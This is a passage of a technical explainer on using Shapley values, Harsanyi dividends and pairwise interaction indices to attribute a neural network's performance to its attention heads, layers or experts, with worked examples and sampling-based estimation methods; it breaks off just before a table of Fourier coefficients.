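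The sign of the score can also help identify attention heads that reduce accuracy. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for such heads in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They trained it further on English examples only, then scored the heads separately for each language by accuracy on 512 examples. They removed every head whose score was reliably negative. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing between four and nine heads raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages.

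The largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3%, so some of the gain didn't depend on which heads were removed. One head had a positive score for Swahili and strongly negative scores for the other 14 languages.

Held and Yang stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained, so their scores describe heads in a mostly intact network. This suits their goal of removing a few heads. When they removed more than 80% of the heads, an older gradient-based ranking did better, though neither method left a model that performed well above chance.

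Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each have eight sub-networks called experts and send each token to two of them. Scoring all 256 experts with 1,000 random orders took just under nine days on one GPU. They then removed experts based on their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems, about 65% of which it normally solves. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts lowered it to zero.

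Because Shapley values are linear in the outcome, the outcome can also have many dimensions. Dixit and colleagues calculated the contribution of each of 1,987 filters in a face-generating network to every pixel of 32 images. Ablating a cluster of filters that contributed to teeth produced a natural-looking smile with closed lips, rather than the hole in the face that the pixel scores might suggest. A Shapley value is a component's average contribution, so it may not predict what the rest of the network produces when that component is removed.

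The smallest of these games is the one in *Circuit Fingerprints* between the query, key and value inputs of a single head. The Shapley value of the query is short enough to write out:

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(Q+K) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(Q+V) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(Q+K+V) − v(K+V)].

Here v measures how strongly the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, the query inputs received most of the credit in the name-mover heads, and the key inputs received most of it in the heads that steer the name-movers towards the correct name. Attention depends on the product of queries and keys, so the two inputs interact by design. But their joint effect cancels when we subtract one score from the other:

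φ_Q − φ_K = ½[v(Q) − v(K)] + ½[v(Q+V) − v(K+V)].

The imbalance in the name-movers therefore reflects the difference between the query's effect without the original key and the key's effect without the original query.

### Layers and the meaning of "absent"

Ablating a whole layer is more drastic than ablating a head. Each layer was trained with all the earlier layers present, and many coalitions leave out most of those layers. A transformer can still run, because an ablated layer adds nothing to the residual stream, but the later layers may receive input unlike any they had in training.

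*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) treated every attention layer and every MLP layer as a player in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, the three highest-scoring layers in each model accounted for between 29.1% and 37.5% of the total score. These layers were near the start of the network, and ablating just one could reduce the model to random guessing.

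To save computation, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four layers at a time, reasoning that a model missing many layers performs at chance. They acknowledge that this inflates the scores by leaving out many near-zero contributions, but maintain that the ranking stays accurate. The limit also means that the scores no longer have to sum to the model's performance. The percentages are shares of the summed scores, not of accuracy.

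Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, argue that running only the first and last layers of an eight-layer model, for example, gives a distorted picture of what either layer contributes to the complete model. They leave out such coalitions and score each layer by varying only that layer and its neighbours, usually within a window of three, five or seven layers, while keeping all the others working. With a window of five, scoring LLaMA-7B requires 512 coalitions instead of 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

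Sun and colleagues used the scores to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. When the pruning method SparseGPT removed 70% of the weights in LLaMA-7B, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.10 with this allocation and 18.42 when every layer lost the same share. This is good evidence for pruning layers unequally, but a comparison with uniform pruning doesn't show whether single-ablation scores would have worked as well.

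*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) samples coalitions separately at several sizes, measured by the number of retained layers, so that no one size dominates. Its outcome is the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. This equals Sun and colleagues' outcome, 1/perplexity, times a constant. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so if two ablations each add a fixed amount to that loss, each multiplies the outcome by a fixed fraction. The layers then appear to be complements even though their effects on the loss are additive.

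How a layer is removed from a coalition can change which layers seem to matter. *TACTICL* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for the layers of TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, by testing every coalition on 47 datasets. When layers were deleted, keeping layer 0 mattered most for performance. When layers were replaced with substitutes, layer 0 was among the safest to compress and layer 11 was the one to avoid compressing. In *All for 1-Bit*, a layer outside the coalition is still present in compressed form, so its score measures how much compressing it hurts the model rather than its full contribution.

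Another possible response to missing inputs is to restrict the orders. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. In a network, we would switch on earlier components first, so that no component works without its usual inputs. But if C has to come first in the three-head network, only the orders C, A, B and C, B, A remain. A and B then get 1/2 each and C gets nothing, because C's information is useless until another head delivers it.

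### When to use a Shapley value

Shapley values suit tasks that need one number per component, such as ranking components across many contexts, dividing a total among parts of the network (its attention layers and MLPs, for example), or suggesting candidates for pruning. Anyone who prunes this way still has to test the chosen components together. In the example with ten interchangeable heads, each head scores 1/110, so a rule that removes everything below 1/100 would remove all ten. The network would then fail completely, even though the ten scores sum to only 1/11.

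Interactions affect Shapley values, but the values do not measure non-additivity. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from individual contributions whether one neuron depends on another or whether two overlap, and they suggest analysing pairs to find out.

Comparing a component's Shapley value with its single damage gives some information about interactions. For two components, D(i) − φᵢ is half the mixed difference. With more components, this gap combines the interactions of i with all the others, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel. In the three-head network, the gap is 1/3 for C and −1/6 for A and B. The negative gap for A reflects its overlap with B but does not show that A is useless without C.

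## Computing interaction indices and choosing among them

The gap between a component's single damage and its Shapley value combines all of its interactions into one number. We can separate them by scoring each pair or larger group of components. Different scoring rules give different results even on the three-head network, where C supplies information that either A or B can deliver.

### Harsanyi dividends

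The Harsanyi dividend of a group S is the part of v(S) that no smaller group inside S accounts for. We first subtract v(none) from every value, so that the empty coalition scores zero, and then work upwards. A single component's dividend is its value when it works alone. A pair's dividend is the pair's value minus the dividends of its two members. A triple's dividend is its value minus the dividends of the pairs and single components inside it. In general,

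m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S. For a pair, this is the mixed difference with everything else ablated.

In the three-head network, this gives the joint effects that we divided among the heads to get their Shapley values. We can do the same calculation starting from the intact network by replacing v(S) with the damage D(M).

| Group | Dividend of v (heads working) | Dividend of D (heads ablated) |
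|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 |

The middle column lists ways to succeed: C with A, or C with B. The −1 corrects for counting success twice when all three heads work. The right-hand column lists ways to fail: losing C, or losing both A and B. Its −1 corrects for counting failure twice when all three heads are lost. Each column reproduces all eight measured values exactly, but the dividend for the pair A and B is 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right-hand column.

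Enouen and Liu (2026), in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, call the two versions inclusion and removal values. The removal value of a group is the sum of the ordinary dividends of that group and every larger group containing it. A group's damage dividend equals its removal value, with the sign reversed if the group has an even number of members. For the group of A and B, the removal value is 0 − 1 = −1, so the damage dividend is 1.

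The two descriptions can differ enormously in length. If any one of ten heads is enough for a task, each of the 1,023 non-empty groups has a dividend of +1 or −1 in v, while D has only one nonzero dividend, for losing all ten. If the task needs all ten heads, v has one nonzero dividend and D has 1,023. Anyone claiming that a network has few interactions therefore needs to say whether they counted them in v or in D.

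Dividends of large groups are also sensitive to noise, because the dividend of a group of s components combines 2ˢ measurements. If each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the dividend of a ten-head group has a standard deviation of 3.2.

### Four indices for pairs

An interaction index replaces the full list of dividends with a shorter one. For pairs, the four best-known indices are all weighted averages of the mixed difference:

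I(i, j) = Σ w(T) · [v(T+i+j) − v(T+i) − v(T+j) + v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T of the other components. They differ only in the weight w(T), which depends on the number t of components in T and the number n under study.

| Index | Weight of each set T |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2 · t!(n − t − 1)! / n! |
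| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6 · (t + 1)!(n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! |

The order is the size of the largest group that receives a score. All four indices satisfy versions of the linearity, symmetry and null-player axioms. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that, for individual components, only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms plus efficiency, but for groups many indices do. Each index therefore needs some further requirement, and the four differ in what they require.

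**The Shapley interaction index** measures how much one component's Shapley value depends on another. For components i and j, it equals i's Shapley value in a network where j always works, minus i's Shapley value in a network where j is always ablated. When C always works, A and B are perfect backups for each other and A's Shapley value is 1/2. When C is ablated, A's Shapley value is 0, so the index for A and C is 1/2. The index does not preserve efficiency across groups, because the Shapley values of single components already add up to the total before the pair scores are added.

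**The Banzhaf interaction index** gives every set T the same weight, which is equivalent to including each of the other components with probability 1/2, independently. The corresponding score for a single component, the Banzhaf value, is its average contribution over all coalitions of the others. This value is useful when we merge two components into one, because the merged component's value equals the sum of the two separate values. A and B have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and merging them gives 1/2, whereas their combined Shapley value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But the Banzhaf values of A, B and C sum to 5/4, which is more than the network achieves.

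**The Shapley–Taylor index** (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*) restores efficiency by requiring the scores of all groups up to the chosen order to sum to v(N) − v(none). Groups below that order receive their dividends, so at order 2 a component's individual score measures only its effect when all other components are ablated. The rest of the total is divided among the pairs. To calculate a pair's score, we switch the components on in random order, take the mixed difference just before the first of the two comes on, and average over orders. This gives small sets T more weight than large ones.

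**Faith-Shap** also satisfies efficiency, but it treats scoring as a problem of approximation. Tsai and colleagues choose the scores for single components and pairs so that adding up the scores inside each coalition comes as close as possible to its value. They minimise

Σ μ(S) · [v(S) − sum of the scores inside S]²,

where μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n,s) · s(n − s)] for a coalition of s components, and C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The fit must be exact for the empty coalition and the full network. With scores for single components only, the same regression produces the Shapley values. With equal weights for all coalitions and no exact constraints, its pair scores are the Banzhaf interactions. The price of a good overall fit is that an individual score no longer corresponds to any simple ablation experiment.

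When we take the mixed difference of a pair among ten components, each of the other eight can be working or ablated. The table gives the total weight on all sets of each size.

| Index | None of the other eight working | Four working | All eight working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Shapley–Taylor | 20.0% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5.5% | 15.2% | 5.5% |
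| Banzhaf interaction | 0.4% | 27.3% | 0.4% |

Suppose two heads can substitute for each other only when the rest of the network is intact. The Shapley interaction index gives that case 11.1% of its total weight, while the Banzhaf index gives it 0.4%. The Banzhaf index mostly reflects interactions in networks with about half their components ablated, which may behave quite differently from the one a researcher wants to understand.

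### The three-head network under each index

| Index | A and C | B and C | A and B | Individual scores of A, B, C | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 3/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 7/4 |

For the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, the individual scores are the ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values. The four indices agree on every sign. Three of them also agree on the pair scores, but only because the network has three components, so each pair has just two contexts, which these indices weight equally. With four or more components, all four sets of weights differ.

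The rows differ in how they treat the triple's dividend of −1, which has no entry of its own when scores stop at pairs. Shapley–Taylor divides it equally, subtracting 1/3 from each pair's score. The Shapley interaction index subtracts 1/2 from each pair's score, or 3/2 in total, even though the heads' Shapley values already divide the same −1 among them. The Banzhaf index and Faith-Shap also subtract 1/2 from each pair's score, but Faith-Shap then adds 1/6 to each head's individual score, which brings the total back to −1. The pair dividend of A and B is zero, so their negative score comes entirely from the triple's dividend.

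Adding up the Faith-Shap scores gives 1/6 for head A alone, where the true value is 0, and 5/6 for A and C together, where it is 1. The sums are exact for the empty and full coalitions and off by 1/6 for each of the other six. Adding up the Shapley–Taylor scores instead gives exact values for the single heads but is off by 1/3 for each of the three pairs, which doubles the total squared error.

Shapley–Taylor also behaves differently when we apply it to damage instead of value. The other three indices only change sign, because they give a context with t other components working the same weight as one with t others ablated. The Shapley–Taylor score for A and B goes from −1/3 to 2/3, and the score for A and C from 2/3 to −1/3. Its largest pair scores therefore reflect the dependence on C when we measure value and the backup between A and B when we measure damage.

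### Disputes over inflated scores and wrong signs

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise the Shapley interaction index for exaggerating interactions. If a task needs all of n components, each pair scores 1/(n − 1), and the pair scores sum to n/2. For ten heads the sum is 5, although the network's total score is only 1. The Shapley–Taylor scores are 1/45 each and sum to 1. The exaggeration is a serious fault in a method for dividing credit, but it matters less if we only want to know how strongly two heads interact on average, since those averages don't need to sum to a particular total.

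A simple way to restore efficiency is to subtract half of a component's pair scores from its Shapley value. Enouen and Liu describe a general version for any order, the k-Shapley interaction index. In the three-head network, the repaired individual scores are 1/6 each, the same as under Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the repair can give individual scores the wrong sign. They consider three inputs that each add 1, plus a bonus c when all three are present. The repaired individual score is 1 − c/6 (they print 1 − c/3, which would not give the correct total). This is negative when c exceeds 6, even though each input adds 1 by itself.

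Their other example is a majority vote, which could represent a network that succeeds when any two of three heads work. Each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has a dividend of −2. The Shapley interaction of every pair is therefore 1 − 2/2 = 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unreasonable for a function that seems to consist entirely of interaction. Each pair's Shapley–Taylor score is 1/3.

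The zero is the average of two opposite interactions. With the third head ablated, the network needs both of the others, and their mixed difference is +1. With the third head working, either of the others is enough, and their mixed difference is −1. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each head 1/3, so its best description of this network has no pair interactions. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +1/3 instead, because it puts more weight on the context with fewer heads working. But it also gives +1/3 when applied to damage, because losing any two heads causes failure and the damages therefore have the same structure as the values. A positive score means complements when we count value and substitutes when we count damage, so the index supports opposite conclusions about the same pair.

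Tsai and colleagues object to Shapley–Taylor with an example of eleven people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1, and each pair loses p because its members may not cooperate. For p = 0.1, a pair's mixed difference is +1.9 if nobody else is working, −1.1 if one other person is, and −0.1 in every larger group. The Shapley–Taylor score is +0.1, the Shapley interaction is 0, and the Faith-Shap score is −0.091, close to the −0.1 they consider natural. They also point out that Shapley–Taylor gives each person an individual score of zero because nobody can do the task alone.

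If these were heads in a network, −0.091 would be the better summary for someone removing a few heads from a mostly working model. +0.1 would be better for someone building a working set from nothing, because the hard step is going from one head to two.

### Three-way exclusive-or

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* argues more broadly that a signed score for a pair cannot distinguish different kinds of cooperation. Its conflation theorem concerns three binary inputs and a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Random values replace missing inputs, so if any input is missing, the average output is 1/2 regardless of the others. When all three are present, the output is 0 or 1. The dividends of single inputs and pairs are therefore all zero, and the triple's dividend is +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input.

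According to the theorem, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and high-order versions of the k-Shapley index return zero for every pair, which hides the three-way effect. The Shapley interaction index and some related scores return ±1/4, which makes it look like three pairwise effects. The paper's method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, gives each input a synergy score of 1/2 and zero for both redundancy and minimum gain.

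The arithmetic is right, but the zeros hold only when the analyst computes scores at least up to triples. If the scores stop at pairs, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap also distribute the three-way effect among the pairs.

| Index | Each pair, if scores stop at pairs | Each pair, if triples also get scores | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | ±1/6 | 0 | ±1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | ±1/4 | 0 | ±1/2 |
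| Shapley interaction | ±1/4 | ±1/4 | ±1/2 |

One objection to the theorem is that third-order scores from Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap recover the whole effect and identify the three inputs that produce it. Individual synergy scores of 1/2 do not show which inputs interact.

The paper responds that higher-order methods still produce one signed number per group, and it tests three of them on trained networks. It divides the combined size of Stochastic Hi-Fi's scores for a pair by the size of the other method's pair score, and it treats ratios of 14 to 108 as evidence of conflation. These ratios cannot establish conflation, because a method that correctly assigned the effect to the triple would have pair scores near zero and therefore also a very large ratio. The ratio of 411 for the Shapley interaction index is puzzling, because the theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 divided by 1/4). Averaging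 scores of +1/4 and −1/4 over inputs before dividing might explain the difference.

The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a list of pair scores cannot rule out a three-way interaction, and that a nonzero pair score may come from one. This is consistent with the paper's own remark that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. For example, three real pair interactions of 1/4 each would produce the same Shapley interaction scores as the exclusive-or does on half its inputs. Third-order scores can also miss the three-way interaction if we average the signed scores over inputs, because the triple's dividend is +1/2 on half the inputs and −1/2 on the rest.

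### What the sign of a pair score describes

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) raises a different objection to Shapley–Taylor, using the example of a sentiment classifier applied to the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Each adjective lowers the sentiment score, so a reader would expect a pair such as "bad" and "awful" to have a negative interaction score, but Shapley–Taylor gives it a positive one.

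Suppose that "bad" alone lowers the sentiment score by 3, "awful" alone lowers it by 3, and the two together lower it by 4. The mixed difference is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. The positive sign means that the second word lowers the score less once the first is present. It does not mean that the pair raises the score.

Tsang and colleagues therefore measure contribution and interaction separately. They measure a group's contribution by its joint effect with everything else absent, v(S) − v(none), which is −4 here. To detect an interaction between two features, they average the squared mixed difference over two contexts, one with all the other features present and one with all of them absent. In the three-head network, this detector gives 1/2 to the pair A and B and 1/2 to the pair A and C, so it detects both the backup and the dependence.

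Using only two contexts keeps the number of measurements low, but it misses interactions that appear only when some of the other components are ablated and some are working. If a network needs any three of five heads, two heads have a mixed difference of zero when the other three are all ablated and when they are all working. The difference is +1 when one of the other three is working and −1 when two are. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare. Their detector ranked interacting pairs perfectly on four synthetic functions, while Shapley–Taylor scored between 0.55 and 0.78 on three of them (0.5 is chance). They built those functions around the kinds of interaction their two contexts can reveal, so the comparison favours their method.

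The objection applies to any score based on mixed differences, not just to Shapley–Taylor, and it also matters for components. If two heads both lower the logit difference and their effects overlap, their mixed difference is positive, so they count as complements. Reporting each head's individual effect alongside the pair's score prevents this misreading.

### The value function determines what a dividend means

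A researcher can calculate Harsanyi dividends from any table that assigns a number to every group of components. Whether the dividends measure the effects of ablation depends on how the researcher filled in the table.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculated what the paper calls Harsanyi dividends among heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. The calculation involved no ablation. Bouchaffra ran each model on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which tokens received the most attention from each head. The number assigned to a group of heads was the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary from problem to problem. The reported dividend for a pair is

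H(i) + H(j) − H(i,j),

which is the mutual information between the two heads, or how much one head's record reveals about the other's. Mutual information can never be negative, so the finding that all pair dividends were positive follows from the definition. The sign is also the opposite of what the paper's own dividend formula gives when applied to entropy.

Matching attention patterns, like similar outputs, do not show how two heads jointly affect the result. Two heads with unrelated attention patterns could both be necessary for the right answer.

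The size of the sample probably accounts for much of the result as well. With 500 examples, mutual information cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 500, which is about 6.215, and nearly all pairs in BERT had about that value. Bouchaffra interprets this as uniform redundancy, but any two heads reach the maximum if each has a different record on every example, because either record then identifies the example and hence the other record. The negative triple dividends, which Bouchaffra interprets as higher-order redundancy, may have the same origin. If heads 0 and 2 of GPT-2 had a different record on every example, the mutual information of each with head 1 would equal head 1's entropy, and the dividend of the triple would be minus that entropy. The reported dividend is −5.403, and the lowest mutual information for a pair in that layer is about 5.4.

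Bouchaffra later removed heads to test a pruning score that adds each head's entropy to half its mutual information with the others. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. When 12% or fewer were removed, random removal was sometimes better. This is modest evidence that the score helps with pruning, but the experiment didn't test whether any two heads have non-additive effects.

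A second line of work uses real masking experiments but treats inputs, not components, as the players. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) mask image regions or words and calculate dividends from the classifier's log-odds for the true answer. They interpret each dividend as an AND rule. For example, a dog classifier might raise its score only when three particular regions are all visible. In image classifiers and several other kinds of network, a few groups of inputs had large dividends and most had dividends near zero.

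Ren and colleagues also prove that dividends must be sparse under three conditions: groups above a certain size have no dividends, the network's average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and confidence does not fall too steeply as more is hidden. These conditions are plausible for inputs, since a good classifier, like a person, should often recognise a half-hidden dog. They are harder to assume for components, because ablating a single early layer can reduce a language model to guessing, and networks are rarely trained to work with half their heads missing. We therefore have to measure separately whether dividends among heads are sparse, and the example of ten interchangeable heads shows that the answer can depend on whether we count value or damage.

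The outcome can also be a list of numbers. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies Shapley–Taylor to pairs of inputs in language models, with all the output logits as the outcome. Each pair therefore gets one interaction value per token in the vocabulary, and the paper reduces these values to a single overall magnitude, which has no sign.

### Which index suits which question

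With about ten components, the experimenter can measure every coalition, so the most informative choice is to calculate all the dividends. Dividends of v show which small sets can do the task, and dividends of D show which small sets the network cannot do it without. An index becomes useful when there are too many dividends to read, or when the question is about typical behaviour across contexts.

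The Shapley interaction index is suited to measuring how much one component's importance depends on another. It gives every context size the same total weight, treats value and damage alike, and is natural to use alongside ordinary Shapley values. Its pair scores should not be reported as percentages of the model's performance.

The two options for dividing performance among single components and pairs are Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. Shapley–Taylor is easier to explain, since each component's individual score is what it achieves alone. It makes most sense when the fully ablated network is a meaningful starting point, for example when someone is assembling a minimal circuit. Faith-Shap is better for predicting the performance of unmeasured coalitions, or when heads achieve nothing alone but contribute steadily in larger groups.

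The Banzhaf index is appropriate when components fail independently and about half are missing, though few interpretability experiments meet these conditions. It is also appropriate when the division into components is provisional and researchers expect to merge some of them later.

If three-way effects are plausible, as they are whenever a task needs several heads in sequence, the analyst should compute third-order scores with Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap. Once the values for all coalitions are known, calculating every index takes almost no extra compute. If a pair's interaction changes sign from one index to another, it depends on which other components are working, and the pair's mixed differences are worth examining individually.

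## Estimating scores when there are too many coalitions

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 heads on five sets of prompts in about 21 minutes on one CPU. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, which is too many to measure, so researchers estimate the scores from a sample.

### Sampling random orders

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so its average contribution over randomly drawn orders is an unbiased estimate. Each order of n components gives one contribution for every component and takes n − 1 new runs, because the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order.

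Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of samples that is always enough. If the contributions lie in a range of width B, the estimate will be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of samples K satisfies

K ≥ B² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

If v lies between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, contributions lie in [−1, 1] and B = 2. Estimating one component's score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 2,950 sampled orders. The same guarantee for all 144 heads at once takes about 6,930.

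That is often not precise enough. If the Shapley values of 144 heads sum to 1, their average is about 0.007. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 100 times as many orders.

Estimating a pair's interaction to the same precision takes more runs. Mixed differences lie in [−2, 2], so B = 4, and one pair needs about 11,800 contexts T. Each context requires four runs, for a total of about 47,200.

For the Shapley interaction index, random orders halve the number of runs. When i and j are adjacent in an order, the experimenter has already measured three of the four values in their mixed difference, and one extra run supplies the fourth. But with 144 heads, a given pair is adjacent in only one order in 72. Estimating all 10,296 pairs this way would still take about 240 million runs, compared with 10,441 for measuring every pair from the intact network alone.

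### Why fewer samples are often enough

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the contributions are −1 and half are +1. Real contributions usually vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.1, about 16 orders give an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, by the normal approximation.

Ghorbani and Zou used a bound that takes the observed variance V into account:

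error ≤ √(2V ln(2/δ) / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where t is the number of samples and R is the width of the range, which they set to 1. They wanted an error of 0.0001 with 95% confidence for each filter in SqueezeNet, a small image network. Hoeffding's inequality with the same range would require about 184 million samples per filter. Their bound requires about 86,000 if the variance is negligible, and they report needing on the order of 100,000.

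The bound needs its second term because the observed variance can miss rare contributions. A component that matters in only one context in a thousand may contribute nothing in the first hundred samples. The observed variance is then zero, so an ordinary standard error would also be zero, as if the estimate were exact.

A logit difference has no fixed limits, so neither bound strictly applies to it. The standard error across orders is still useful, as long as the experimenter also looks for rare, large contributions.

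### Stopping early and focusing on the top components

Ghorbani and Zou also reduced the work by stopping partway through each random order. They started from the intact network and ablated filters one at a time, in reverse order. Inception-v3 stopped working after losing about 10% of its filters, so they ended each pass there and counted all remaining contributions as zero. This eliminated more than 90% of the runs. The resulting scores depend almost entirely on contexts in which at least 90% of the filters work, so they are poor evidence about what a small group of filters could do alone.

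The other shortcut was a bandit algorithm, which uses the results so far to decide what to sample next. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 filters with the highest Shapley values. After each round, they calculated a confidence interval for every filter and continued sampling only those whose interval contained the current 100th-highest score, since the others were clearly above or below it.

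On SqueezeNet, bandit sampling needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 CPU cores each. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of bandit to find important neurons. Bandit sampling is a good choice for finding the top components, but scores far from the cut-off are less precise because they get fewer samples.

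### Updating every score with each run

The methods so far use each run to estimate scores for only one or two components or pairs. *SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the formula for interaction indices so that every run contributes to every score. For a pair i and j, a coalition's value is added if the coalition contains both components or neither, and subtracted if it contains exactly one. The value's weight depends only on the coalition's size and on how many of the two components it contains. Measuring one coalition of GPT-2 heads therefore updates the estimates for all 10,296 pairs.

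SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, multiplies each coalition's value by its weight, and divides by the probability of drawing that coalition. The average of these quotients is an unbiased estimate of any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom. If σ² is the variance of one quotient, the probability of an error greater than ε after K draws is at most σ²/(Kε²).

Sharing runs can add noise because values from similar coalitions no longer cancel directly. Suppose the fully ablated network scores 0 and nearly every other coalition scores 1. Almost every mixed difference is then exactly 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. If we instead estimate the Banzhaf interaction from single coalitions, each draw contributes about +4 or −4. The average approaches zero, but its standard error is still about 0.04 after 10,000 runs. Sharing runs therefore helps most when we need scores for many pairs.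 For a few chosen pairs, measuring complete mixed differences is usually better.

Stratified sampling reduces sampling variation by dividing coalitions into groups, for example by size, and estimating each group's average separately. This keeps a chance excess of large or small coalitions from distorting the result. *SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) introduces a stratified estimator for interaction indices of any order, with guarantees for finite samples.

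Regression is a third approach. Faith-Shap scores are the best fit to the coalition values under particular weights, so we can sample coalitions according to those weights and solve the least-squares problem on the sample. KernelSHAP does this for Shapley values, and KernelSHAP-IQ extends it to Shapley interactions. The number of unknowns limits this approach. With 144 heads, a model with a constant, single-head scores and pair scores has 10,441 coefficients, so we need at least that many coalitions unless we assume many of the coefficients are zero. Adding triples raises the number to 497,785. Fumagalli and colleagues also point out that regression cannot estimate a chosen subset of the interactions without estimating the rest.

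### Sharing prompts, contexts and replacements

When we measure a mixed difference directly, its four values should come from the same prompts, the same context T and the same replacement values. Suppose a prompt's difficulty shifts all four values by the same amount, which has a standard deviation of 2 logits across prompts, and each value also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. With shared prompts, difficulty cancels and the mixed difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 logits per prompt. With separate prompts for each value, the standard deviation is about 4.0 logits, and reaching the same precision takes about 100 times as many prompts.

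*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* calls this diamond sampling and proves when sharing reduces the variance. The four covariances between values that differ by one component, such as v(T+i) and v(T), must sum to more than the two covariances between values on opposite corners, such as v(T+i+j) and v(T).

For ten GPT-2 heads, the condition held for all 45 pairs, and sharing contexts reduced the variance by a median factor of 886 (range 108 to 9,807). These factors overstate the practical saving because the comparison was with an estimator that draws a separate batch of contexts for each of the four values. An experimenter who follows the definition of the mixed difference would use the same context for all four anyway. The figures also come from a stored table of coalition values under mean ablation, so they reflect shared contexts and not shared random replacements.

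On a synthetic task with eight inputs, the factor was 3.58. On a three-way exclusive-or, the condition failed and the factor was 0.86–0.87, so sharing made the estimate slightly less precise. This can happen because switching one input flips an exclusive-or and switching a second flips it back, so opposite corners can be more alike than neighbouring ones. Sharing is still the sensible default because the possible gain is large and the measured loss was small.

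### Fourier coefficients and the Banzhaf factor

Another way to save runs is to assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by writing the value function as a sum of parity patterns:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of members of T that are in S),

where the sum runs over every group T. Each pattern is +1 when an even number of T's members are working and −1 when an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the average, over all coalitions, of v(S) times the pattern for T.

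Converting these coefficients to Banzhaf interactions takes only a few steps. Switching on component i reverses the sign of every pattern whose group contains i, so the change is −2 times the pattern's earlier value. Patterns without i do not change. Taking differences for all members of T therefore multiplies a pattern by (−2)^(size of T) if its group contains all of T, and removes it otherwise. The Banzhaf index then averages over all contexts with equal weight. Any pattern that also involves components outside T is +1 in half of those contexts and −1 in the other half, so it averages to zero. Only the pattern for T itself remains, and

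Banzhaf interaction of T = (−2)^(size of T) · F(T).

In the three-head network, where C supplies information and either A or B can deliver it, the coefficients are as follows.

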